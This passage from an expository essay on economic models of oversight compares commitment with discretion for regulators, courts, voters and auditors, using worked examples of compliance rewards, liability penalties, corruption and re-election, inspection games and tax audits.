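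So discretion can make an overseer too lenient as well as too stingy. In the example of the firms, it wants to withhold a promised reward from those who complied, while here it wants to give rewards it threatened to withhold. In both cases, agents respond to what it will want to do later.

In the last row, the overseer rewards the agents least likely to have complied, which makes sense if accuracy is the only aim. Compliance is hardest to guess when half of all agents comply and easiest when nearly all or nearly none do. Few agents in this example would comply unprompted, so the overseer can guess more accurately by discouraging compliance. In a similar example in Penn (2025), *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, this raises accuracy by just over one percentage point, with compliance at 13% instead of 81%.

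No regulator would announce such a rule, but officials judged by how rarely they reward the wrong firm have a reason to prefer low compliance. Penn and Patty show that the overseer never gains by discouraging compliance if, whatever decision it has made, it would rather the agent had complied, and if it doesn't prefer to get its decisions wrong. An overseer that cares only about accuracy fails the first condition, because after refusing a reward it would rather the agent had not complied, since the refusal was then correct.

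The firm example has a milder version of this. If each act of misconduct lowers the overseer's payoff by less than 2, its best promise is to reward compliant firms slightly less than half the time. No dishonest firm then takes the measure, so every reward goes to an honest firm. The overseer gains about 30 from the rewards but sees 40 acts of misconduct instead of the 25 it would see under discretion. This promise is also awkward to keep, because the overseer now knows that every compliant firm is honest and would like to reward them all.

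Agents may also be able to fake compliance, which Penn and Patty model as an easier action that raises the score. In one of their examples, the best single cut-off produces 65% compliance and 35% cheating. A rule that rewards high and low scores but not middling ones cuts cheating to 21%, while compliance slips to 63% and accuracy rises from 61% to 62%. Rewarding low scores makes faking less attractive because an agent who does nothing now has some chance of being rewarded. Again, the overseer has to commit to decisions that it knows will often be wrong.

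These models all concern conduct, whereas *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) considers an overseer that wants to match its decision to the agent's type, using a score that agents can raise. If the overseer also values the activity that raises the score, it will commit to reacting to the score more strongly than accuracy alone justifies. Once agents have acted, it wants only to match the decision to the type.

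In Patty and Penn's models, the cut-off that produces the most compliance depends on how well the score separates the two kinds of conduct, and not on what the overseer believes about how many agents will comply, whereas the most accurate cut-off always depends on that belief. A regulator that aims at accuracy will therefore want to revise its rule whenever that belief changes, while one that aims at compliance can leave the rule alone unless the measurement changes. The models assume that the overseer ignores the unfairness of refusing the reward to people who complied, and many regulators could not ignore it.

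### A court that judges intentions after harm

In the examples so far, the overseer wants agents to do more of something safe. When the job involves taking worthwhile risks, an overseer that judges an agent's type afterwards can also deter honest agents from taking them. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) models this with a court. Its applications include a doctor choosing how to deliver a baby and an official deciding whether to approve spending on a project that may be overpriced.

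A doctor deciding whether to operate has test results, which a court could later examine, and her own judgement, which it could not. A well-meaning doctor wants to operate only if success is likely, while a biased one wants to operate regardless, perhaps because operations pay better. If an operation fails, the court looks at the test results, estimates how likely the doctor is to be biased, and punishes her if bias seems likely enough.

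Suppose operating is the right choice unless the tests and the doctor's judgement are both unfavourable. A good penalty F for failures after unfavourable tests then has to do two things. It must stop a biased doctor from operating when everything points against it. She gains 1 from operating whatever happens and loses F if it fails, so F must be at least

1 + (odds of success when both are unfavourable).

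It must also leave a well-meaning doctor willing to operate when the tests are unfavourable but her judgement is favourable. She gains 1 from a success and loses 1 + F from a failure, so F can be no more than

(odds of success when only the tests are unfavourable) − 1.

Sometimes no penalty can deter biased doctors and still let well-meaning ones use their own judgement. Suppose, as in Kuvalekar and colleagues' charts, that 9 in every 13 operations would succeed, the doctor's judgement is right 75% of the time and 55% of doctors are well-meaning. If the tests are right 74% of the time, any penalty between 1.26 and 1.37 works. If they are right 76% of the time, deterring biased doctors takes a penalty of at least 1.24, but well-meaning ones will tolerate no more than 1.13. Any penalty high enough to deter the biased doctors then has a chilling effect, stopping well-meaning ones from using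 their own judgement.

More reliable tests cause the problem because they make an unfavourable result a stronger predictor of failure. Both kinds of doctor therefore have more reason to fear punishment after such a result, but only the well-meaning doctor also minds the failure itself, so the largest penalty she can tolerate falls faster than the other doctor's.

Kuvalekar and colleagues compare an overseer that fixes the penalty in advance with one that decides it afterwards, with no upper limit on the penalty. With the same values, and a court that punishes only if the doctor is more likely than not to be biased, the model gives the following results, measured as successes minus failures per 1,000 patients.

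| Reliability of the tests | Penalty fixed in advance | Court decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 510 | 506 |
| 76% | 482 | 452 |

With the less reliable tests, a penalty fixed in advance makes every doctor choose correctly. But a court that cared only about punishing bias wouldn't impose it. If all doctors choose correctly, a failure is no evidence of bias. The doctor is still well-meaning with probability 55%, so the court acquits. Biased doctors would then start operating when they shouldn't. When the court has discretion, they have to do so in about 7% of the cases where everything points against operating, which is just enough to keep the court willing to punish. They have the same effect as the 25 dishonest firms that go on misbehaving, because the overseer is willing to act on what it sees only if some bad types still behave differently from the good ones.

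Discretion does more damage with the more reliable tests. A doctor whose operation fails after unfavourable tests now looks biased, and the court punishes her without restraint. Doctors foresee this, so none operates after an unfavourable test, even when she thinks she should. In the main version of the model, a lawmaker sets only the maximum penalty and leaves the rest to the court. Promising restraint in this way can be as valuable as promising a reward, since the cap raises the 452 back to 482, though it can't raise the 506 to 510.

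The table also shows that a small improvement in the tests can make patients worse off, even when the penalty is chosen well, although a large enough improvement would help. Improving the doctor's own judgement always helps in the main version of the model. Kuvalekar and colleagues regard the size of the chilling effect in practice as an open empirical question.

In the model, it helps to make the penalty depend only on the evidence and the outcome, as under strict liability, where the court forms no opinion of the defendant's character. Two obvious alternatives don't work. Allowing the court to punish excessive caution changes nothing, because a doctor who doesn't operate looks more likely to be well-meaning, so the court doesn't want to punish her. Having the court ask what the doctor must have known, instead of what her motives were, doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse.

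Law and politics have many effects similar to the chilling effect. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue in *Over-Accountability* that officials make the decisions people expect good officials to make, even when those decisions are wrong. One pattern they describe is persistence, in which an official sticks to her original policy after the evidence has turned against it. The pressure to persist is a particular worry for an overseer that wants to learn, because it discourages the agent from acting on what she has learned.

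### The case for discretion

In Patty and Penn's model, the ability to commit never harms an overseer, since it could always commit to doing what it would have done anyway. But this result applies to an overseer that knows the odds and chooses the best possible rule, so a particular promise can still be worse than none.

One drawback of a binding promise is that the overseer knowingly rewards bad types. In the example of the firms, 20 of the 50 rewards (40%) go to dishonest firms, compared with 20% under discretion. If each act of misconduct does only 1.5 in harm, the overseer pays 50 to prevent harm worth 37.5. A promise that stops the overseer from removing an official it already knows is corrupt is even harder to defend.

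Commitment also keeps the overseer from learning which firms are dishonest. Under discretion, the 25 firms that don't take the measure reveal themselves as dishonest, so the overseer knows where to send its inspectors. Under the binding promise, all 100 firms look alike. If identifying a dishonest firm is worth v to the overseer, its loss from each act of misconduct must exceed 2 + v for the commitment to be worthwhile. v may be close to zero for a regulator that can do little with the names, but for an electorate choosing who will govern next, this information may be most of what matters.

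Good behaviour can hide an agent's type even when the agent isn't imitating another type. In the election model of Ashworth and colleagues, politicians don't know their own ability, but high effort can still mask it so well that voters end up worse off overall. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole count screening officials among the main benefits of re-election, although having to face re-election may also lead officials to pander to public opinion.

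The most serious objection to commitment is that the overseer may have been wrong when it made the promise. Suppose it believed that 60 of the 100 firms were honest and bound itself to pay half the time, but 90 are honest. All 100 firms would also have complied under discretion, and the overseer would have chosen to reward them all, for a net gain of 50. Because of its promise, it rewards only half of them and gains 25, without deterring any additional violations.

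The overseer can lose much more if it is mistaken about danger. Suppose it loses 3 from each act of misconduct, so that the promise to give the reward half the time looks worthwhile. After the firms have complied, the overseer discovers that it loses 10, rather than 4, from each light inspection of a dishonest firm. Honouring the promise now brings a net loss of 170, while the 25 acts of misconduct it prevented would have brought a loss of 75. An overseer with discretion would have suffered those 25 acts and then withheld every reward.

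The overseer could have avoided both losses with a conditional promise that named a different reward for each finding. This works for discoveries the overseer can foresee and describe in advance, and the case for discretion is strongest for discoveries it can't. But the dishonest firms in the example comply only because they expect to be paid half the time. If they think the overseer will probably make a discovery that releases it from its promise, the expected reward falls below 1 and they go back to misconduct.

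## A model of corruption with and without commitment

In the example of the firms, the overseer was tempted to break its promise because it couldn't tell honest firms from dishonest ones. An overseer that knows exactly who is dishonest can find its word just as hard to keep. Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita (2025), in *Corrupt Voting*, study voters who find out that a politician is corrupt and then have to decide whether to re-elect him. Each term in office has four steps:

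1. Everyone learns whether the politician is honest or corrupt.
2. Somebody offers him a bribe. Its size, u, varies at random between 0 and 1, and only he knows it. Honest politicians always refuse.
3. If he takes the bribe, the public finds out with probability κ. It learns that he took one, but not how large it was.
4. Voters keep him or replace him. Replacing him costs them c, for instance because a new government needs time to learn the job.

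A bribe of u costs voters σu, where σ is at least 1, and more than 1 if bribed decisions waste money, as when a politician orders an unnecessary building so that his party friends can win the contract. A corrupt politician who stays in office remains corrupt. An honest one remains honest for another term with probability λ, while a newcomer is honest with a lower probability, η₀. Voters therefore always keep an honest politician, and the only open question is what they do with corrupt ones.

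### Which bribes a corrupt politician refuses

Suppose voters keep a corrupt politician with probability β₀ if no bribe has come to light and β₁ if one has. Taking a bribe gains him u at once, but with probability κ the public finds out, and his chance of re-election changes from β₀ to β₁. Let V be what starting another term is worth to him, and let the discount factor δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 next term. The bribe then costs him δκ(β₀ − β₁)V on average, so he takes it only if u is at least

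γ = δκ(β₀ − β₁)V.

The politician refuses any bribe below this cutoff. If exposure doesn't change how people vote, then β₀ equals β₁, the cutoff is zero, and he takes every bribe. He does so even if voters remove every politician they know to be corrupt, because he will lose office whether or not he takes them.

The cutoff is highest when voters always remove a corrupt politician they have caught and always keep one they haven't (β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 0). Suppose they do this, bribes of every size between 0 and 1 are equally likely, δ is 0.9 and κ is 0.5. The politician takes a bribe in a share 1 − γ of his terms. His average takings per term, counting refused bribes as zero, are (1 − γ²)/2. So

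V = (1 − γ²)/2 + 0.9 × [1 − 0.5(1 − γ)] × V,

where the square bracket is his chance of keeping office. Since γ is 0.9 × 0.5 × V, or 0.45V, this becomes

0.225γ² − 0.55γ + 0.225 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.52. The politician refuses just over half of all bribes, but his average takings fall only from 0.50 to about 0.37, because he refuses only the small ones. Voters catch him in about 24% of his terms, so he lasts a little over four terms on average.

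The politician behaves like Becker and Stigler's officer, who stays honest because his job pays more than he could earn elsewhere. But the politician gains only bribes from office, and he turns down a small one only so that he will still be there when somebody offers a large one. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on his patience. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, he would refuse only bribes below 0.17.

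### What voters do if they decide afterwards

The harm from the bribe is already done by the time of the election. Voters knew that the politician was corrupt before they caught him, so they learn nothing new from catching him about what he will do next term. They have the same reasons to keep or replace him as if they had not caught him.

Suppose corrupt politicians take every bribe, so that the average bribe is 0.5. An honest politician saves voters 0.5σ a term for as long as he stays honest, which makes him worth 0.5σ/(1 − δλ) more to them than a corrupt one. A newcomer arrives one term later and is honest with probability η₀. So voters replace a corrupt politician only if

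c < δη₀ × 0.5σ/(1 − δλ).

With σ = 1, λ = 0.8 and η₀ = 0.2, values that Levine and colleagues use in an example, the right-hand side is about 0.32. Voters replace every corrupt politician if the replacement cost is below this and keep them all if it is above. If no newcomers were honest, voters would keep a politician they knew to be corrupt at any replacement cost, however small.

*Corrupt Voting* proves in its main theorem that without commitment, in any equilibrium where voters strictly prefer what they are doing, they treat exposed and unexposed politicians alike, and a corrupt politician takes every bribe. If voters can fix their rule in advance, they do best over a middle range of replacement costs by removing only the corrupt politicians they catch. In the worked case, the ranges are as follows.

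| Replacement cost c | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Remove every corrupt politician | Remove every corrupt politician |
| 0.03 to 0.32 | Remove every corrupt politician | Remove only those caught |
| 0.32 to 0.88 | Keep everyone | Remove only those caught |
| Above 0.88 | Keep everyone | Keep everyone |

For example, if the replacement cost is 0.5, voters who start with a corrupt politician and can't commit lose 0.50 a term. If they can commit to removing him if they catch him, their average loss falls to 0.42. This average includes the cost of replacements and gives less weight to later terms.

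Over many terms, the three rules have quite different results.

| | Keep everyone | Remove only those caught | Remove every corrupt politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms with a corrupt politician in office | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Terms in which he takes a bribe | 100% | 39% | 50% |
| Average bribe per term | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Replacements per 100 terms | 0 | 19 | 50 |

Voters face the fewest bribes when they remove only the politicians they catch, even though this leaves a corrupt politician in office for four terms out of five. But the bribes he takes are large, so voters lose slightly more to bribery in the long run than if they removed every corrupt politician. They may still prefer to remove only those they catch, because they pay for far fewer replacements. The threat of removal also deters small bribes immediately, while finding an honest politician may take several replacements.

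### Two promises that voters would like to break

To remove only the politicians they catch, voters have to promise both to remove exposed politicians and to keep corrupt ones who have not been exposed. Which promise they regret depends on the cost of replacement. In the worked case, they would rather keep the politician they have just caught if that cost is above 0.23, and remove the corrupt politician they haven't caught if it is below.

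Voters can deter a corrupt politician from taking bribes only if they also promise to keep him in office when he refuses them, even though that promise sounds perverse. If he expects to lose office for being corrupt whatever he does, he has no reason to refuse a bribe. A constitution that bars convicted politicians from office could help voters carry out the promise to remove a politician, but it wouldn't make them keep one in office.

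Levine and colleagues think that voters tend to keep politicians of this kind. Their example is Huey Long, an American politician whom many people believed to be corrupt, although nobody proved the charges. Voters kept re-electing him until his assassination. But this is weak evidence of commitment, because voters would also have kept him if they expected replacing him to leave them worse off.

### Why better monitoring can hurt voters

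Better monitoring raises the cutoff, so corrupt politicians take fewer bribes. But voters also catch a larger share of the bribes that remain, so a rule that requires them to remove everyone they catch can make them replace politicians too often.

Levine and colleagues give an example in which replacing a politician costs 1.5, more than the largest possible bribe, and the discount factor is 0.95. If voters have to remove everyone they catch, they do best when the chance of catching a bribe is about 26%. Raising it to 50% reduces a corrupt politician's average takings from 0.36 to 0.30 per term, but the chance that voters have to replace him rises from 12% to 18% per term, which adds about 0.09 to their costs. The extra replacements bring in a few more honest politicians, but not enough to make up the difference. When the chance of detection is about 50%, voters would do better to go back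 to keeping everyone, and corrupt politicians would take every bribe again.

Random forgiveness solves the problem. A corrupt politician cares about the chance that he will lose his job over a bribe, not about whether he escapes because nobody noticed or because voters forgave him. If voters catch 52% of bribes and forgive half the politicians they catch, he faces the same 26% risk as before and behaves in the same way. Better monitoring can't make voters worse off, because they can always restore the earlier outcome by forgiving more often.

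A lottery among politicians caught taking bribes would be hard to defend in public. In the model, voters could get the same result by checking half as often, which would also reduce the expense of checking, though the model does not include that expense.

Better monitoring does harm in this example because the replacement cost is very high. In the worked case with a replacement cost of 0.5, catching every bribe instead of half of them would reduce the voters' average loss from 0.42 to 0.40 per term, with no forgiveness. So the example is a reason to look for ways to lower the replacement cost, and only in unusual cases a reason to audit officials less.

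### If voters don't know who is corrupt

The conclusion that voters can't deter bribery without commitment depends on their knowing the politician's type before they vote. If they don't know it, they can learn something about how he will behave in the future by catching him taking a bribe, and they may want to remove him even if they never promised to.

The worked case can illustrate this with two changes. Voters can't see who is corrupt, and honest politicians stay honest. Again, 20% of newcomers are honest. If voters remove anyone they catch and keep everyone else, a corrupt politician faces the same choice as before and refuses bribes below 0.52. Voters catch him with a probability of 24% in his first term. A politician who gets through that term without being caught is therefore honest with probability

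0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76) ≈ 25%.

A politician whom voters have caught is certainly corrupt, and a newcomer has a 20% chance of being honest. As long as replacing politicians is easy, voters want to remove one they have caught and keep one they haven't. They therefore follow the rule that previously required commitment, just by choosing whichever politician is more likely to be honest each time.

This suggests that without commitment, exposure should do the most damage to politicians whom voters had trusted and the least to those whom everybody already considered corrupt. Voters usually suspect corruption without being certain of it, so exposing a bribe should normally do some damage.

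*Optimal Retention in Agency Problems* (Banks and Sundaram, 1998) establishes a more general result of this kind. A principal hires a series of agents whose types she doesn't know, and she can influence them only by deciding whom to keep. Although she can't commit to a rule beforehand, there are equilibria in which she keeps an agent only if his results exceed a certain level, and in which better types choose better actions. She is willing to dismiss an agent with poor results because they suggest he is a worse type, so punishing bad performance also helps her select better agents.

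In a working paper from the same year, *Optimal Retention in Principal/Agent Models*, Banks and Sundaram report that each type of agent is more productive when the principal is unsure about types than when all agents are of that type. But they find that adding uncertainty about types can't benefit the principal, apart from cases they call uninteresting. So an overseer shouldn't stay ignorant of its agents' types in the hope of strengthening their incentives.

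### Why voters may replace a politician with a good record

Kartik and colleagues found that voters can be sure of eventually finding a good politician and keeping him only if they can't get opportunists, the politicians who may shirk, to work all the time. This is true even when voters can learn about a politician's type from his record.

The condition is easiest to see when voters receive one of two signals each term, pass or fail, and the signal is right with probability p. Holding office is worth 1 a term to a politician, and effort costs him k. Suppose he always works and voters remove him after any fail. Starting a term is then worth

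V = (1 − k)/(1 − δp)

to him. Working instead of shirking raises his chance of a pass from 1 − p to p. So effort is worthwhile if

δ(2p − 1)V ≥ k.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and an effort cost of 0.3, a signal that is right 80% of the time makes V 2.5. Effort then gains him 1.35, far more than 0.3. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, V is about 1.52 and effort gains him about 0.27, which is less than 0.3. In that case, no other re-election rule would keep him working all the time either.

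With the poorer signal, every equilibrium ends in lasting effort. Since opportunists who have just taken office sometimes shirk, voters strictly prefer an incumbent who they are nearly sure is good to a newcomer. A good politician therefore has some chance of building so strong a reputation that voters never remove him. An opportunist can't stay forever. If voters learn what he is and expect him to shirk, they replace him, and if he keeps working, it is only because he might otherwise lose office. Each replacement gives voters another chance of getting a good politician who stays, and eventually they get one.

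With the better signal, voters may never get lasting effort. Kartik and colleagues construct an equilibrium where this happens. A new opportunist works some of the time. Once he passes, he works every term until he fails, and voters then replace him.

Voters do this even though the politician still has a better reputation than a newcomer. Suppose that 20% of newcomers are good, that new opportunists work half the time and that the signal is right 80% of the time. A politician who passes in his first term is good with probability

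(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 29%.

From then on both types work, so a later fail is bad luck and his reputation stays at 29%. But voters expect that an opportunist would shirk after that fail if they kept him, so keeping him would give them only a 29% chance of effort, compared with 60% from a newcomer (the 20% who are good, plus half of the other 80%). So they replace him. Their belief is self-fulfilling, because an opportunist who expects to lose office after one fail has no reason to work after it. Good politicians also lose office this way, because one signal in five is wrong, so voters never keep anyone permanently.

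Kartik and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium without lasting effort, voters sometimes replace a politician whose reputation is better than a newcomer's. They attribute the difference between good and bad outcomes to political norms, meaning what voters and politicians expect of each other. A promise not to dismiss politicians for a single bad result would help in such a case, but nobody in the model can make one.

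The guarantee of lasting effort is also weaker than it sounds. When good types are rare and voters can easily replace politicians, new opportunists almost always shirk, so voters may endure many bad terms before they find a good politician. If politicians retire or die, voters have to start the search again. The proof assumes voters care only about the current term. Kartik and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result survives with a single voter who looks ahead, and a regulator is probably more like that voter.

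### Voters who have no preference

The first formal models of elections as a way of disciplining politicians left out differences in type. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumes that all politicians have the same abilities and preferences. The voter sees only performance, which is the politician's effort multiplied by luck, and re-elects the incumbent if performance reaches a target. Ferejohn states that voters can't commit to choices they will later find unattractive.

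The targets nevertheless deter shirking because the voter has nothing to gain by departing from them, as Gieczewski and Li (2023) explain in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on Ferejohn's paper. She can't change the incumbent's past performance, a replacement would be just as good, and she loses nothing by replacing him. Since she is indifferent between the two politicians, she may as well do what she said she would. Any series of targets is therefore credible, and the voter can do as well as she could with full commitment.

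This argument is fragile, because any reason to prefer one politician to the other breaks the tie. Levine and colleagues add two such reasons, a cost of replacement and the chance that a newcomer is honest, and the voters' threat usually disappears. It can survive when the two balance. In the worked case, for any replacement cost between 0.23 and 0.32, there is an equilibrium in which voters without commitment are indifferent and corrupt politicians refuse some bribes. Levine and colleagues set such equilibria aside because they aren't robust and because voters would be acting for no good reason, a criticism that also applies to Ferejohn's voters.

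Gieczewski and Li also correct an error in Ferejohn's original paper, which concluded that the best target is the same every term. Ferejohn overlooked that a high target in a later term makes staying in office until then less valuable, which reduces effort in earlier terms. In an example where luck is uniformly distributed and the cost of effort is proportional to effort, Gieczewski and Li find that the best targets start high and then fall. A politician's chance of re-election rises from 50% at the first election towards about 68%.

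The corrected plan brings back time inconsistency. The voter sets easy targets for later terms because they encourage effort now. Once those terms arrive, she would do better to restart the plan, with its tough first target, if politicians had not expected her to. She doesn't have to restart, because keeping to the old plan is still an equilibrium. But politicians who thought she might restart would have less reason to work hard in their early terms.

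### How much commitment voters need

A voter who can use a politician's whole record has still more reason to promise leniency. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) looks for the best re-election rule in a model much like Ferejohn's. In each term, conditions are either good or bad. In good conditions the politician chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and in bad conditions nothing he does will help. The voter sees the result but can't tell bad luck from shirking.

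Let e be the cost of full effort, when a term in office is worth 1, and let δ be the discount factor. If the voter looks only at the current term, the most effort she can get in good conditions is a fraction δ/e of full effort, or full effort if δ/e is more than 1. One of the paper's simulations uses δ = 0.85 and e = 0.9, which gives about 94% of full effort.

She can do better by letting the politician build up job security. Under the best rule, she removes a newcomer who fails in his first term. Each success makes a politician's position safer and each failure makes it less safe, but one with a good enough record can survive a failure. With these values, 18 successes in a row earn him the office for life, after which he does no work. The prospect of life tenure motivates him to make full effort in good conditions until he is one success away from it.

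No contract binds the voter to this promise, but she would gain nothing by breaking it. If she dismissed a politician who had earned his security, all his successors would shirk and she would replace each in turn, so she would get no more from them than from him. However, Acharya and colleagues recognise that voters stuck with an idle politician for life might persuade themselves and everyone else to start afresh.

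They therefore add a floor below which the voter's prospects can never fall. The higher the floor, the less commitment she has. The floor changes the best rule only by capping the politician's job security. He can still earn some protection against later failures, but never enough to stop working altogether. A two-term limit would be a poor substitute because every politician shirks in the second term. In their model, it gives the voter only 1/(1 + δ) of what she gets from the best rule based on the current term alone, or 54% in this example.

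Acharya and colleagues show that a voter with little ability to commit can still do better by considering a politician's past than by judging each term separately. If good conditions occur 80% of the time, as in their simulation, a rule based on the politician's record leaves the voter better off at every point than any rule based only on the current term, so she never prefers to switch to the simpler kind of rule.

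In another extension, politicians differ in ability, so the voter loses more by dismissing a good one. Some politicians can never succeed, and she tries one after another until somebody does. If able politicians are rare, she hesitates to dismiss the one she has found, and it can be best to give him more job security than a newcomer would need in order to work. He may therefore work less later on. Levine and colleagues treat the cost of replacement as a fixed number, but here part of it comes from the shortage of good replacements.

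Acharya and colleagues are more optimistic about promises than Levine and colleagues, mainly because their politicians remember how the voter treated earlier politicians. In *Corrupt Voting*, a politician's behaviour can't depend on whether voters kept their word in the past, so voters lose nothing later by breaking it. Memory deters an overseer from breaking its promise only if agents can tell when it has done so. In Acharya and colleagues' model, every departure by the voter is public. Firms would notice if a regulator closed a programme, but they might not notice if it quietly began to inspect one member more often.

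## Why successful deterrence removes the reason to inspect

Most of the models so far take the chance of detection as given. In practice an overseer has to decide whether to inspect, and inspections cost money. If the threat of inspection makes everyone comply, inspections find nothing, and an overseer who is free to skip them would rather save the money. Firms that foresee this go back to cheating.

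### An inspection game

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm that complies gains nothing. A firm that cheats gains 2 if the overseer doesn't inspect it and loses 8 if the overseer does. An inspection costs the overseer 1, and catching a cheating firm is worth 5 because it prevents that much harm.

If the overseer inspects with probability y, cheating brings the firm an average of

2(1 − y) − 8y = 2 − 10y,

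so the firm cheats if y is below 20% and complies if y is above 20%. If the firm cheats with probability x, an inspection brings the overseer 5x − 1. The overseer therefore inspects if x is above 20% and stays away if x is below 20%.

Under discretion, neither side can settle on one action. If every firm complied, the overseer would stop inspecting, and firms would start to cheat. Once every firm cheated, the overseer would inspect them all, and firms would start to comply again. In the only stable outcome, firms cheat 20% of the time and the overseer inspects 20% of the time, which leaves firms indifferent between cheating and complying, and the overseer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

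Among 100 firms, the overseer then makes 20 inspections and catches 4 of the 20 cheats. The inspections cost it 20, and the 16 cheats that escape do harm worth 80, for a total loss of 100. It would also lose 100 if it never inspected.

An overseer that could commit to inspecting slightly more than 20% of firms would end all cheating, at a total cost of just over 20. But each inspection would look like a waste of money at the time, because the overseer would already know the firm was complying.

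This makes the share of inspections that find a violation a poor measure of deterrence. In the example it is 20% under discretion and zero under commitment. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites New York City's inspections of illegally divided housing. Inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases before the city used data to predict violations, and in over 70% afterwards. The inspectors had become better at finding dangerous buildings, but the figures don't show whether fewer landlords were illegally dividing their housing.

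### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

Suppose the overseer raises the firm's loss from being caught cheating from 8 to 18. If y is the inspection rate, cheating now brings the firm 2 − 20y, so inspecting 10% of the time is enough to deter it. Under discretion, the overseer uses the whole benefit of the larger loss to inspect less.

| Per 100 firms | Loss of 8 if caught | Loss of 18 if caught |
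|---|---|---|
| Inspections under discretion | 20 | 10 |
| Firms that cheat under discretion | 20 | 20 |
| Cheats the overseer catches | 4 | 2 |
| Overseer's total loss under discretion | 100 | 100 |
| Overseer's total loss under commitment | just over 20 | just over 10 |

Cheating stays at 20% because, at that rate, the average harm an inspection prevents equals its cost, whatever the penalty. If firms cheated less, the overseer would stop inspecting. At 20%, saving 10 on inspections lets two more cheating firms escape, and they do another 10 of harm.

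Cheating does fall when inspections cost the overseer less or when catching a cheat is worth more to it. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, the overseer would break even on inspecting at a cheating rate of 10%, and cheating would fall to that level. The same would happen if inspections still cost 1 but catching a cheat were worth 10. So a regulator that can't commit to inspecting may deter more cheating with cheaper inspections than with bigger fines.

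Having more honest firms can also fail to reduce cheating. Reinganum and Wilde, in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*, assume that some taxpayers comply voluntarily while the rest act strategically. If 60 of the 100 firms in the inspection game always complied, 20 of the other 40 would still cheat. If 75 always complied, 20 of the other 25 would cheat. Each additional honest firm makes the overseer less inclined to inspect, so a larger share of the remaining firms cheat, until inspection is worthwhile again. Total cheating falls only when more than 80 firms are honest, and by then the overseer has stopped inspecting and all the others cheat.

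### What a clean record does to suspicion

An overseer that keeps records has another reason to stop inspecting, because each clean inspection makes the next one seem less worthwhile. Suppose that, with the original payoffs, a firm can cheat only while a loophole is open, and cheats 60% of the time when it is. Each year, an open loophole has a 10% chance of closing and a closed one has a 10% chance of opening. The overseer can't see whether the loophole is open, and starts by putting the chance that it is at 50%. This makes the chance of cheating 30%, so the overseer inspects.

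If the inspection finds nothing, the probability that the loophole was open falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A year later, allowing for a possible change in the meantime, the probability that it is open is 33%. The chance of cheating is then 19.7%, slightly too low to justify an inspection, so the overseer skips a year. Its suspicion then rises enough to justify another inspection, and if that also finds nothing, the overseer skips the next two years.

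Che and colleagues study this problem in continuous time. They find that an overseer that uses its records only to decide whether an inspection is worthwhile today does no better in the long run than one that ignores them. It inspects fully while its suspicion is high and cuts back as soon as inspection is only just worthwhile, so its suspicion never falls any further. At that point it does equally well whether it inspects or not, so it would have done just as well by always inspecting. Tips from whistleblowers or victims improve matters, at least if cheating doesn't change in response, because the overseer can learn from them without inspecting.

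An overseer that looks further ahead will sometimes inspect even when the immediate benefit doesn't justify it, because what it learns will help it decide when to inspect later. Che and colleagues show that these extra inspections can partly replace commitment. Firms expect them and cheat less, and heavier penalties again reduce cheating. The gain disappears if firms can see the inspection record, because they then adjust their cheating to the overseer's current level of suspicion.

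### Making an audit worth the money

If the overseer also writes the contract or sets the tax, it can choose terms that give it a reason to audit later. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal who contracts with a producer that may claim high costs when its costs are low. The principal can't promise an audit, so the contract has to give the producer a reason to comply and the principal a reason to check. Khalil finds that the principal asks a high-cost producer for more output than it would if it knew the producer's costs.

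A bigger order can reduce lying. Suppose an audit costs 1, half of 100 producers have low costs, and a producer caught lying forfeits its payment. If the payment is 5, audits pay for themselves when one high-cost claim in five is false, which means 12.5 false claims alongside the 50 true ones. If a bigger order raises the payment to 6, audits pay for themselves when one claim in six is false, and the number of false claims falls to 10. The principal reduces lying by ordering more than it would otherwise want, which is the trade-off Khalil describes between efficiency and noncompliance.

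Khalil also finds that audits are more likely without commitment than with it. One probable reason is that a bigger order gives a low-cost producer more to gain from lying, so deterring the lie takes more audits. Frequent inspection therefore doesn't prove that a regulator has solved its commitment problem.

Corruption can also remove the reason to audit. In *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006), an auditor who colludes easily with the agent can be useless to the principal, however severe the sanctions for fraud.

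Tax audits differ from most inspections because the taxpayer has already reported his own behaviour. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, argue that auditing everybody at the same rate may therefore be unwise. Their article *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance* (1986) treats audits and tax returns as responses to each other.

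Suppose the tax rate is 25%, the fine equals the unpaid tax, and an audit costs $500. An audit recovers half of any hidden income in tax and fines, so it breaks even when the taxpayer has hidden $1,000. In the outcome where people with different incomes file different returns, everyone hides exactly $1,000. The agency can work out what each person really earns, but it can't collect the missing tax without an audit, and it is indifferent about auditing.

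To stop people from hiding more income, the agency has to audit low returns more often than high ones. In this example, it audits nearly half of all returns except those near the top of the income range, where the rate falls to zero. Most people pay what they owe on average, but the highest earners pay about $250 less than they owe. So an agency without commitment can end up favouring the rich even though it doesn't want to.

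A committed agency can get honest returns from everyone. *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) shows that if taxes and fines are fixed sums, the cheapest way to do this is to audit every return below a certain income and none above it. If everyone who can afford it owes $1,000, for example, the agency audits anyone who reports less than that. Nobody who can pay then pretends to be poor, so the agency audits only poor people who told the truth. An agency with discretion would soon stop making these audits. However, *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) finds that delegating them to a manager with suitable incentives can achieve as much as full commitment.

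### Committing to standards, to inspections, to both or to neither

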